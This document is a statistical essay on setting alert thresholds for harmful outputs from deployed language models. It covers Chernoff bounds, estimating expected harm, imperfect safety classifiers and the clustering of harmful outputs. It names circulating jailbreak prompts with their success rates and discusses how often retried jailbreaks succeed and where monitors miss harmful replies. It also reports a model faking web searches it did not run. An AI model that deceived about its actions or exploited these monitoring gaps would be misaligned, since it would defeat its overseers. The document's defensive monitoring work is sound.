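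Pelekis also proves that when a Poisson count with mean μ reaches a threshold k by chance, its average value is at most k + μ/(k + 1 − μ). With μ = 50 and k = 74, this bound is 76. False alarms therefore tend to exceed the threshold only slightly, so a day with 90 harmful outputs deserves a much quicker response than a day with 74.

### Computing the exact distribution

The Poisson-binomial probability of exactly k harmful outputs is defined as a sum over every set of k requests. For k = 50 on the invented day, there are more than 10^235 such sets, too many to sum directly.

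A simple recursion does the job instead. It takes the requests one at a time and keeps a running list of the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, … harmful outputs so far. The list starts with probability 1 for a count of zero. Request i then changes each entry to

new P(k) = (1 − p_i) × old P(k) + p_i × old P(k − 1),

since k harmful outputs can arise in two ways. Either there were already k and this request got a harmless reply, or there were k − 1 and this one got a harmful reply. After one jailbreak attempt the list is 0.7, 0.3. After two it is 0.49, 0.42, 0.09.

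To find P(S ≥ 72), the operator computes only the entries from 0 to 71 and subtracts their sum from 1. For 1,010,100 requests this takes about 73 million small updates, which a laptop can do in about a second. The invented day has only three kinds of request, so a program can be faster still if it calculates a binomial distribution for each kind and combines the three.

Computing the whole distribution takes longer. The list of probabilities grows with every request, so the work grows with the square of the number of requests, reaching about half a trillion updates for a million requests. Peres, Lee and Keich (2020) still treat the recursion as the gold standard for accuracy in *Exactly computing the tail of the Poisson-Binomial Distribution*. It adds only non-negative numbers, which avoids subtractions that could cancel most of a result and leave mainly rounding error.

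Faster methods use the Fourier transform, which adds positive and negative numbers. Peres and colleagues found that two popular methods of this kind could not recover probabilities below about 10^−16. One returned zeros, and the other returned values too large by many orders of magnitude. These errors don't affect an alert at α = 0.001, but they matter in genetics, where researchers often need much smaller probabilities.

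Their remedy uses the θ from the full Chernoff bound. Before applying the Fourier transform, they replace each p_i with p_i e^θ/(1 − p_i + p_i e^θ). This moves the mean of the distribution to k, which makes the probabilities of interest large enough to calculate accurately. They reverse the change afterwards. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of requests.

The altered probabilities also show how harmful outputs are usually split among the request types when the total is high by chance. For k = 76 on the invented day, they give about 17 harmful outputs from ordinary requests, 17 from borderline requests and 42 from jailbreak attempts, instead of the usual 10, 10 and 30. If 60 of the 76 came from ordinary requests, chance would be a much less plausible explanation.

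The recursion is hard to use in practice because it needs every p_i, and an operator rarely has good estimates of these for live traffic. It is more practical for a fixed test set, where researchers can estimate each p_i by putting the same question to a model many times. They could also use the repeated answers that Angell and colleagues collected.

### How rare a behaviour could OpenAI detect?

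The same calculation can also show how common a behaviour must be before a sample of a given size is almost certain to include it.

Williams and colleagues measured twenty known categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and also wanted to test whether the model had developed any new kind of misalignment. Before looking at the production data, they publicly predicted that no new kind would occur above a certain rate. The sample contained about 700,000 replies. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% risk of missing one or more, divided equally into 0.5% for each kind.

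The detectable rate is then the lowest rate at which the probability of nine or fewer appearances is at most 0.005. The exact binomial calculation gives a rate of 20.0 expected appearances in 700,000 replies, or 2.86 per 100,000.

The lower-tail Chernoff bound gives a similar answer with less computation. Setting exp(−μh) to 0.005 with k = 9 gives 22.6 expected appearances, or 3.2 per 100,000. To guarantee 2.86 per 100,000 with this bound, the researchers would have needed about 790,000 replies, 13% more. The extra replies would be a real expense if people had to read them, while an exact calculation adds no expense.

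The binomial distribution assumes equal probabilities and independence, and both assumptions are unusually safe here because Williams and colleagues sampled replies at random from a much larger pool. Each sampled reply has the same chance of showing the behaviour, even if some of the underlying requests are riskier than others. Random sampling also makes the draws independent. Even if one shared prompt caused all the bad replies in the pool, a random sample would still pick them up in proportion to their number.

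The weak assumption is that the audit notices any behaviour that appears ten times. The evidence for this is one earlier success, the detection of "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues describe this evidence as limited because the behaviour was fairly common. If the audit recognised only half of all instances and still needed to see ten, the lowest rate it could detect would double to 5.7 per 100,000.

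The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. On the stated assumptions, this is good evidence against a new behaviour as common as 2.86 per 100,000, but rarer behaviour could easily have gone unnoticed. A new behaviour as rare as extremism was for GPT-5.2, at 0.8 per 100,000, would have only about a 6% chance of appearing ten or more times in such a sample.

### Counts weighted by severity

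So far every harmful output has counted as one. An operator who wants a nerve-agent recipe to count for more than an offensive joke can give each request i a weight w_i, so that a harmful output adds w_i points to the day's score. The full Chernoff bound still applies, with 1 + p_i(e^(θw_i) − 1) as the factor for request i.

The mean-only bound also works with weights if the operator first divides every score by the largest weight, so that each request contributes a value between 0 and 1. McAllester and Ortiz, in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, prove that such a value never has a larger exponential average than a 0/1 variable with the same mean, so the same derivation still holds. However, the bound treats all the risk as if it came from outputs with the largest weight.

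Suppose 49.5 of the 50 harmful outputs expected each day are minor and count one point each, while the other 0.5 are severe and count 20 points each. The expected score is 59.5. At α = 0.001, the mean-only bound gives a threshold of 229 points, the full bound gives 152, and an exact calculation gives 130. On a day with the usual number of minor outputs, about four severe ones are enough to reach 130, but it takes nine to reach 229, so the mean-only bound is nearly useless for detecting severe outputs.

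McAllester and Ortiz studied an extreme version of this problem in language statistics, the *missing mass*, which is the total probability of the words that have not yet appeared in a sample of text. It is a weighted sum of indicators, one for each word, that equal 1 if the word is missing and 0 otherwise. Each word's weight is its probability. Common words have large weights but are hardly ever missing, while rare words are usually missing but have tiny weights. Hoeffding's, Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities fail to give a useful upper-tail bound for such a sum.

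Their solution uses the weight and the probability of each term together:

P(W ≥ E[W] + t) ≤ exp(−t² / Σ(w_i² / ln(1/p_i))),

where W is the weighted sum and E[W] its mean. A heavy term does little damage if its probability is small enough. For the missing mass this works beautifully, because the probability that a word is missing falls exponentially as its weight rises. The deviation probability is then at most exp(−mt²), where m is the number of words in the sample, whatever the language.

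Severity weights don't have this property, because a reply that is twenty times as bad isn't exponentially rarer. A service also has a huge number of low-risk requests, each of which adds to the sum in the denominator. On the invented day with all weights equal to one, the formula gives a threshold of 832, which is lower than the 1,918 from Hoeffding's inequality but ten times the mean-only Chernoff threshold.

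A simpler remedy is to count minor and severe outputs separately, so that the operator doesn't have to decide how many minor outputs are as bad as one severe output. In the example, the operator could investigate any day with at least 74 minor outputs or at least 5 severe ones. The Poisson tail probabilities for the two alerts add up to about 0.00085, which is within the false-alarm limit of 0.001.

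## Estimating the expected count, and counting with an imperfect classifier

The thresholds for the invented day assume an expected count of exactly 50, but a real operator has to estimate μ. Suppose the operator estimates 50 and sets the threshold at 79, but the true expected count is 87.5, which is 1.75 times as high. The count then reaches 79 on more than four days in five, even though harmful outputs have not become more common. If the estimate is instead too high by the same factor, the true expected count is about 29, and harmful outputs have to become 2.8 times as common before an average day reaches the threshold.

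Errors of this size are normal even in careful forecasts. An operator can estimate μ by measuring the harm probabilities of individual requests, or by counting harmful outputs in a sample of traffic.

### Measuring one request at a time

We can estimate μ, the sum of the harm probabilities, by measuring p_i for a random sample of requests and scaling up the total, but this works badly on the invented day. A sample of 1,000 requests has only a 9% chance of including any of the 100 jailbreak attempts. The estimate is about 20 if the sample includes none of them and about 320 if it includes one, so it is almost never near the true value of 50.

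A few large harm probabilities make up most of the total, and a small sample usually misses them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these missed probabilities from the sampled ones. They call p_i the "elicitation probability" of a request. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, −ln p for the riskiest requests shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

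Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in a hundred has a harm probability p above 0.0001 and one in a thousand has p above 0.001. The values of −ln p at these thresholds are 9.21 and 6.91, so −ln p is multiplied by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in rarity. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 and 3.89, so the method predicts that one request in 10,000 has a harm probability above 0.0056 and one in 100,000 has one above 0.02. Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten largest values in the test set.

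The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers calculated the probability that various Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

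An error of a factor of ten is small for such a long extrapolation, but too large for setting an alert. Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability that at least one of many requests would get the harmful answer, which is almost equal to the expected count when it is small. With 1,000 test requests, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20. The forecasts were meant to help developers judge whether a harm that never appeared in testing is likely to appear after release, and they are accurate enough for that. They are too imprecise for an operator who needs to know whether to expect 50 or 80 harmful outputs a day.

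In a smaller but more realistic experiment, they sent the same requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times and checked the replies for useful instructions. The forecasts of the largest harm probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

The method requires a smooth tail, which the invented day doesn't have. If the sample contains no jailbreak attempt, its ten riskiest requests are nearly all borderline ones with p = 0.001, and extrapolating from them won't predict a jailbreak attempt's p of 0.3. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. They also assume that the test requests resemble the real ones, but people who misuse a model change their requests when they learn what works.

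Measuring even one small p_i takes many samples. If a request has a harm probability of 0.0001, there is a 95% chance that 500 replies will include no harmful one. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they use importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more readily, and draw replies from the copy. They weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the copy would. Harmless replies get a weight of zero. The average weight over all the replies estimates the original model's harm probability.

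For example, suppose half of the copy's 500 replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of them. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 0.0001. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. Making the altered copy requires the model's weights, which a company testing its own model has but most outside testers don't.

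Their estimates took less compute, so they could also study what happens when people ask for the same thing in different words. A language model reworded each of 309 harmful questions 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. The rewording often changed the harm probability by several powers of ten. For one question put to Phi-4, the probability was below one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the riskiest new wording. Even if the other 24 versions had no risk, the average over the 25 would be about 0.8%, thousands of times the original figure. An operator who measures only one wording of each question can therefore get μ badly wrong, even if each measurement is precise.

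Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the highest harm probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts different wordings of the same question in both groups.

### When people try again

Users whose request fails often send it again, and each attempt adds its own p_i to μ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how success grows with the number of attempts. They assume that harm probabilities vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). For large N, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is approximately

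1 − N^(−a) × Γ(a + b)/Γ(b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter a controls how fast the failures disappear. If it is small, many requests have harm probabilities close to zero and keep failing.

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues used a = 0.4 and b = 4, which gives an average harm probability of 9.1%. The exact version of the formula gives a success rate of 41% within ten attempts, 74% within 100 and 89% within 1,000. If every request had this average probability, the success rate would be 61% within ten attempts and almost 100% within 100.

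These differences affect the expected count. If 100 people each send one such request, μ is about 9. If each of them tries up to ten times and stops after succeeding, μ is about 41. An estimate that ignored the retries would be too low by a factor of more than four.

Feng and colleagues fit the Beta distribution to the number of successes for each request, which avoids treating a rough estimate of each p_i as exact. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (1.25 according to the paper's introduction), compared with 12.04 points for a simpler baseline. The fitted values apply only to the set of requests and the attack method that produced them.

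This assumes that repeated answers to one request are independent trials. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption and warns that shared conditions in the system serving the model could make the answers correlated. The usual margins of error would then be too narrow.

μ also depends on how many requests of each kind arrive, which we can't learn from a test set. Most safety test sets consist almost entirely of dangerous requests, but ordinary and borderline requests contribute 40% of the expected count on the hypothetical day.

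### Forecasting from real traffic

If the model is already in service, the operator can count harmful outputs on past days. A new model has no such record, but it will probably receive requests similar to those its predecessor received. Williams and colleagues used this idea in the OpenAI study that supplied the rates for violent wrongdoing and extremism.

They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write a new reply. A language model then grades the new replies, and the forecast is the share it labels as a given kind of misbehaviour. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

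OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the real rates, and made the others in retrospect. They compare the forecast rate with the true rate and express the error as the larger divided by the smaller, so forecasts of half and double the true rate both have an error of 2. The average error was 1.75 and the median was 1.5.

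The next table shows four of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, chosen to range from a perfect forecast to the worst one. It converts the rates to daily counts for a service with a million replies a day, and adds the threshold that the mean-only Chernoff bound would give if the operator trusted the forecast.

| Category | Forecast per day | Threshold from forecast | Real expected count per day | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
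| Violent wrongdoing | 159 | 209 | 159 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 365 | 439 | 634 | 1.7 |
| Extremism | 13 | 29 | 46 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 17 | 35 | 352 | 21 |

In three of the four categories, an average day would be far above the threshold. The forecasting error for harassment is typical, but the count is so large that chance variation is relatively small, so the alert would go off every day.

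Such an alert is still informative, because extremism really had become more common than under GPT-5.2 and the forecast had predicted only part of the increase. But the operator can't detect later changes with an alert that goes off every day, and so should replace the forecast with real counts as soon as some are available.

The error of 21 for calculator hacking, the fake web searches first seen in GPT-5.1, came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live service. Williams and colleagues checked this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. They concluded that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 if the simulation had been perfectly realistic. They have since changed the pipeline they suspect caused most of the problem.

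Assuming that rates would not change was a surprisingly strong alternative to the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better overall on the measure that the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better where a forecast is most useful, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

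Even a perfectly realistic simulation has sampling error. The study had about 200,000 conversations for each of the three releases before GPT-5.4. A sample of that size from the invented day would contain about ten harmful outputs, and a count of ten is compatible with 24 to 93 harmful outputs a day across the whole service. According to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer harms, estimates for individual requests may be the only option, despite their larger errors.

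The sample must also match the traffic the alert will cover. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, programmers using the model through its API, and conversations with attached files. Outsiders have access to even less data. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from a public dataset described in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44.

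### Replacing μ by an upper limit

For a fixed threshold, the Chernoff bound rises with μ, so it remains valid if the operator overestimates μ. The operator can therefore protect against underestimates by using an upper confidence limit for μ.

Suppose we know only that yesterday's count was 50. The 97.5% upper limit on μ is the value at which a count of 50 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. For a Poisson count this limit is 65.9, and Hoeffding's 1956 theorem shows that it is also safe for independent requests of unequal risk. Using μ = 65.9 instead of 50 raises the threshold from 79 to 99.

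The lower-tail Chernoff bound can also supply the upper limit on μ, without a Poisson calculation. Setting exp(−μh) to 0.025 with k = 50 gives μ = 71.7, and the threshold becomes 106. Slack in the Chernoff bounds then raises the threshold twice, first through the limit on μ and again when the threshold is calculated from that limit.

The limit falls quickly with more days of data. The table assumes a count of 50 on every past day. Its last column gives the chance of an alert on a day when the better jailbreak raises the expected count to 80.

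| What the operator knows | Value used for μ | Threshold | Chance of an alert with the better jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ exactly | 50 | 79 | 59% |
| Thirty past days | 52.6 | 82 | 41% |
| Seven past days | 55.5 | 86 | 20% |
| One past day | 65.9 | 99 | 0.3% |

The alert is almost useless against this jailbreak with one day of data, but with thirty days it does about two thirds as well as it would if μ were known exactly.

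There is a 2.5% chance that the upper limit is below the true μ, in which case the false-alarm probability may exceed 0.001. Otherwise the bound holds as before. The 2.5% applies once per baseline, not once a day, so an operator whose limit is too low may have too many false alarms for as long as that baseline stays in use.

A forecast needs a larger margin than a real count. If an operator multiplies a forecast of 50 by the average error factor of 1.75, the expected count becomes 87.5 and the threshold becomes 125. This threshold is higher than the one from a single day of real counts, but it still gives no guarantee, because some errors are much larger than the average.

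Past days help in estimating the expected count only if they resemble the day ahead. Williams and colleagues found that rates can vary considerably from week to week under a single model, so an estimate from thirty days may be less accurate for tomorrow than it appears in the table. A baseline can also include harm that the operator should have noticed. If the better jailbreak was already circulating during those thirty days, the alert will be set as if 80 harmful outputs a day were normal.

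### Counting flags

Nobody can read a million replies a day, so a classifier has to do most of the counting. It raises a *flag* when it labels a reply as harmful. Some flags are false positives, and some harmful replies get no flag.

Let d be the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If these rates are the same for every kind of request, request i leads to a flag with probability

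q_i = d p_i + f(1 − p_i).

The number of flags is also a sum of 0/1 indicators with unequal probabilities. If the flags are independent, every bound so far applies with q_i in place of p_i. For n requests, the expected number of flags is dμ + f(n − μ).

Suppose the classifier detects 90% of harmful replies and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On the hypothetical day, it raises about 1,055 flags, of which 45 are correct and 1,010 are false. The Chernoff threshold is 1,179 flags.

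The expected number of harmful outputs has to rise from 50 to 188, a factor of about 3.8, for the expected number of flags to reach the threshold of 1,179. With a perfect classifier, a factor of 1.58 would be enough. On a day with the better jailbreak, the number of flags has only a 0.2% chance of reaching the threshold. Using the exact Poisson tail would lower the threshold by about 20 flags, but the expected number of harmful outputs would still have to more than triple.

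But the number of false flags also varies by chance. The total number of flags has a standard deviation of about 32, and each additional harmful output adds only 0.9 flags on average. An operator can estimate the number of harmful outputs by subtracting the expected false flags from the total and dividing by d − f, but on a normal day this estimate has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 36.

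False flags also make the alert sensitive to changes unrelated to harm. If the false-positive rate drifts from 0.10% to 0.12%, the classifier raises about 200 more flags a day, the same increase that 225 extra harmful outputs would cause, and the alert goes off almost every day. If the service gains 100,000 ordinary requests a day, the number of harmful outputs hardly changes, but the 100 extra false flags set off the alert about one day in four.

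An operator doesn't need d or f to set a threshold, because past totals of flags give the expected number directly. Thirty days averaging 1,055 flags give an upper limit of 1,067 on the expected daily count and a threshold of 1,191, so having to estimate the baseline raises the threshold only slightly here. This works only if the false-positive rate stays steady and the operator adjusts the threshold for the volume of traffic. Without d and f, the operator also can't tell what an increase in flags means.

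### How good are current monitors?

The operator's 0.1% false-positive rate is close to what some companies achieve in practice. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system at Anthropic that flags help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. On the invented day's traffic, that would be about 505 flags instead of 3,838. Some flags may be correct, so the false-positive rate is effectively at most 0.05%.

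If the operator's classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.05% and still detected 90% of harmful replies, the threshold would be 640 flags. The number of harmful replies would have to triple before the expected number of flags reached that threshold. Halving the false positives has a limited benefit because their random variation falls only with the square root of their expected number.

A false-positive rate measured on one kind of traffic can be badly wrong for another. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model works on computing tasks. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On separate test data, it detected 93.1% of the harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. With the same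 thresholds, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

For a service with a million harmless sessions a day, the two rates would produce 54,400 and 5,600 false flags a day. An operator who used the test data to set the threshold for ordinary coding would never see an alert. The harmless test sessions were probably harder to classify because many resembled attacks, which makes them useful for comparing monitors but not for estimating μ.

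Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. At a stricter setting, Alfano and colleagues' classifier flagged three of the coding sessions, or 0.09%. Three flags are consistent with a long-run rate from 0.02% to 0.27% (190 to 2,700 false flags per million sessions). To measure a rate of 0.1% to within about 3% of its value, an operator needs around 1,000 false flags, which requires around a million harmless requests.

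The detection rate is at least as uncertain. Zhao and colleagues applied two classifiers of toxic language to the same user messages from 2023 and 2024. One flagged 8.12% of the messages and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked the messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier had missed many that the other caught.

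Ecologists use such overlaps between two catches to estimate how many fish a lake contains. If every flag was correct and the two classifiers missed toxic messages independently, the share of toxic messages was 8.12 × 6.05/3.73, or about 13.2%. Toxic messages that neither classifier flagged would then make up 2.7% of all messages, and the classifiers' detection rates would be 62% and 46%. These figures are rough because some flags were wrong and a message that is hard for one classifier to detect is often hard for another.

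The classifier may also miss more of the harmful requests that the model answers, which are the ones an operator wants to count. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that all seven monitors in the main test caught a smaller share of these requests than of the harmful requests that the model refused. A detection rate from a general test set can therefore be too high for harmful replies. If the classifier detects 45% of them instead of 90%, the number of harmful replies has to rise about six and a half times before the expected number of flags reaches the threshold.

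### Reviewing the flags

The operator can recover most of the lost sensitivity by having a better classifier, or a person, check each flag. Suppose this second stage confirms 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones. On a normal day it confirms about 43 correct flags and 10 false ones. The threshold for confirmed flags is 83, which the expected count reaches if the number of harmful outputs rises by a factor of only 1.7. This requires about 1,055 reviews a day instead of a million.

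Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind combine a classifier that uses little compute with one that uses more, mainly to reduce total compute. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage passes about 10% of traffic to the second. Because the first stage doesn't block anything by itself, it can be set to miss fewer harmful exchanges even if that produces many false positives. For the same reason, an operator who counts confirmed flags can use a first stage that flags many harmless exchanges.

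Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a different rule. They accept the low-compute classifier's result when its score is very low or very high, and use a language model only for the scores in between. This combination used the language model less than 10% of the time and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, though the margins of error were wide.

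If the reviewers are reliable, the number of flags they reject gives the false-positive rate on current traffic, so the operator can notice when that rate drifts. But the reviewers never see the harmful replies that the first stage missed.

### Grading a random sample

To find harmful replies that the classifier missed, someone has to check replies it didn't flag. A random sample can include the kinds of harmful reply that the classifier tends to miss, and a slow, careful grader can check it. Such graders can have very few false positives. In the OpenAI study, the grader labelled 0.8 in 100,000 of GPT-5.2's replies as extremism, so its false-positive rate for that category was at most 0.8 in 100,000 on the replies it graded, which is less than a hundredth of 0.1%.

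A random sample contains few harmful outputs because they are so rare. If the operator grades a random tenth of all replies perfectly, the expected count in the sample is 5 and the threshold is 16. The number of harmful outputs has to rise by a factor of 3.2 for the expected count to reach the threshold, about as much as with the unreviewed flags. The next table compares the options.

| What the operator counts | Expected on a normal day | Threshold | Rise in harm needed to reach it on average | Chance of an alert with the better jailbreak |
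|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful outputs, without error | 50 | 79 | 1.6 times | 59% |
| Flags confirmed by the second stage | 53 | 83 | 1.7 times | 29% |
| Flags, with 0.05% false positives | 550 | 640 | 3.0 times | 0.4% |
| Harmful outputs in a random tenth of replies | 5 | 16 | 3.2 times | 0.7% |
| Flags, with 0.1% false positives | 1,055 | 1,179 | 3.8 times | 0.2% |

Sampling is even less efficient for measuring misses. On the invented day, about 5 of the million unflagged replies are harmful. If the operator grades a random 10,000 of the unflagged replies, the sample will almost certainly contain no harmful ones. The operator could then conclude, with 97.5% confidence, only that the classifier missed fewer than about 370 harmful replies that day.

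The operator can find more misses by sampling most heavily where they are likely. Suppose 4 of the 5 missed replies are among the 1% of unflagged replies with the highest classifier scores. Grading all of that 1% takes about 10,000 gradings, the same as the random sample, but finds 4 harmful replies instead of none. The operator should still grade some of the other replies at random and weight each harmful one by the inverse of its chance of selection. If one in a hundred is graded, each harmful reply found there counts as 100.

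Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for harms too rare to appear in their simulation. Its weighting corrects for uneven sampling, as in the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, but the large weights make the total vary widely. One harmful output found in the lightly sampled group would add 100 to a count that is normally about 50. The estimate is therefore more useful for checking the detection rate over several months than for a daily alert.

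## Whether harmful outputs occur independently in deployed systems

The Chernoff threshold is too low if harmful outputs tend to come in groups or rise together, even when the average used to set it is correct. Suppose the expected count for the invented service is 40 on half of all days and 60 on the other half, so the average is 50. The count then reaches the threshold of 79 on about one day in 190, although the bound is one day in 1,250.

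### Independent replies to linked requests

Suppose the operator knows all of the day's requests and the model doesn't change. Chance then affects only which words the model samples, and it samples them separately for each reply. Knowing one person's reply therefore doesn't help predict a stranger's, even if both sent the same jailbreak. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, because the outputs are independent given the requests and the model, and it is approximately true for most replies.

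Stored answers are an exception. Some services store the answer to a common question and send it to everyone who asks. Suppose 200 people receive the same stored answer, and that the model had a 0.001 probability of making it harmful. The expected number of harmful outputs is 0.2, the same as for 200 separate answers. But the actual number is either 0 or 200, which adds about 40 to the variance instead of 0.2. That would nearly double the example day's variance of 41.

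Conversations are another exception, because each reply becomes part of the next request. A model that has explained the first step of making a weapon may be more likely to explain the second. Nobody can list such requests in advance, because their content depends on earlier replies. AI agents that read each other's messages or edit the same files have this problem on a larger scale, because one agent's harmful output can enter the input of many others.

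An operator who sets a threshold in the morning doesn't have the list of requests anyway. The day's total risk, M = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n, is then random too, and its variance adds to that of the count:

variance of S = average of Σp_i(1 − p_i) + variance of M.

Ordinary variation in the mix of requests raises the hypothetical day's variance only from 41 to 50. Larger increases come from *clusters*, which are groups of risky requests whose outcomes are linked, and from a *common shift*, which raises or lowers many harm probabilities together. In the example with expected counts of 40 and 60, the shift adds 100 to the variance, for a total of 150. A count that varies more than independence allows is *overdispersed*.

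### A few users with many harmful outputs

Besides retrying jailbreaks that fail, users often ask for more when one works. The best recent evidence on how much this matters comes from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies publicly to users on the social network X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million of these conversations in February and March 2026 and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. A language model screened them, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 cases in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In all but 57 of these, the user presented the person in the image as someone other than themselves.

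The cases came from 839 of the 19,998 people who had requested images. Of these, 669 had one case each. The other 170 had 857 cases, and the nine most active had 309. If the cases had been spread at random across all 19,998 people, only about 55 would have had more than one.

Fontana and colleagues don't publish an estimate of dispersion by user, but their totals imply a lower limit. The usual measure is the variance in cases per user divided by the mean, and this ratio is about 1 if cases fall at random. Here it is at least about 8.5, its value if the nine most active users had about 34 cases each and the other repeat users had three or four each. Some of the variation must reflect how much people use Grok, since a person who requests a hundred images has more chances to appear among the cases than a person who requests one.

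The variance of the daily count wasn't necessarily 8.5 times its mean. A user who got one such image every day would hardly make the daily count more variable, whereas a user who got 34 in one evening would cause a large spike. The published figures don't distinguish between these patterns, although repeat users contributed a substantial share of cases throughout the period.

The daily rates do suggest overdispersion. On average, 3.05% of the image conversations were confirmed cases. With about 1,350 image conversations a day, the rate would stay between 2.1% and 4.0% on about 95% of days if cases occurred independently. Several days were above 4%, and one was slightly above 6%, more than six standard deviations from the average. The number of conversations varied daily, and rates vary more on days with fewer conversations, but chance could plausibly explain the highest rate only if that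 day had as few as about 300 conversations.

These results cover only public image requests on X after it restricted the feature, and harm may be more or less concentrated elsewhere. Concentration differs even between social networks for AI agents. On one such network, Moltbook, ten accounts produced 141,258 of the 688,418 toxic, manipulative or malicious items (20.5%), according to *Form Without Function* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that most toxic posts on another network came from many moderately toxic accounts.

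### One jailbreak, many users

People also copy jailbreaks from each other. Zhao and colleagues, who gave the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations, looked for prompts that were exact copies of ones circulating online. They found these seven most often between April 2023 and May 2024:

| Jailbreak prompt | Times used | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
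|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

A use counted as a success if either of two toxicity classifiers flagged the reply, and the number of users was estimated from IP addresses. The models are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the way people share prompts has probably changed less.

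The table combines two kinds of cluster, because dozens or hundreds of people used each prompt and the average person used it several times. The table pools more than a year of traffic, so it can't show whether the uses came in bursts or whether a prompt's successes were linked. A success rate of 62% could mean that the prompt worked about six times in ten every day, with no common shift. It could also result from a common shift, if the prompt worked nearly always until OpenAI changed the model and rarely afterwards.

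Exact copying was also frequent in a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for abusive, coercive or otherwise disallowed user messages. Of the messages they flagged, 37.4% exactly duplicated an earlier one. Their search for jailbreaks flagged 6,403 messages but only 2,199 distinct texts, and one version of "Do Anything Now" appeared 191 times. These figures count user messages, so they don't measure how many replies were harmful.

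Both datasets probably overstate how common jailbreaks are on commercial services. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *JailbreakHunter* that anonymous public platforms typically attract more attempts than services such as ChatGPT, and Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their rates as typical of deployed models. The datasets are better evidence that copying happens than of how much it adds to the variance of a commercial service's daily count.

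### Accounts that act together

Counting by account can hide a cluster if one person or organisation controls many accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies ran campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million replies from Claude for training their own models, an average of nearly 700 per account. In one campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. In another, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

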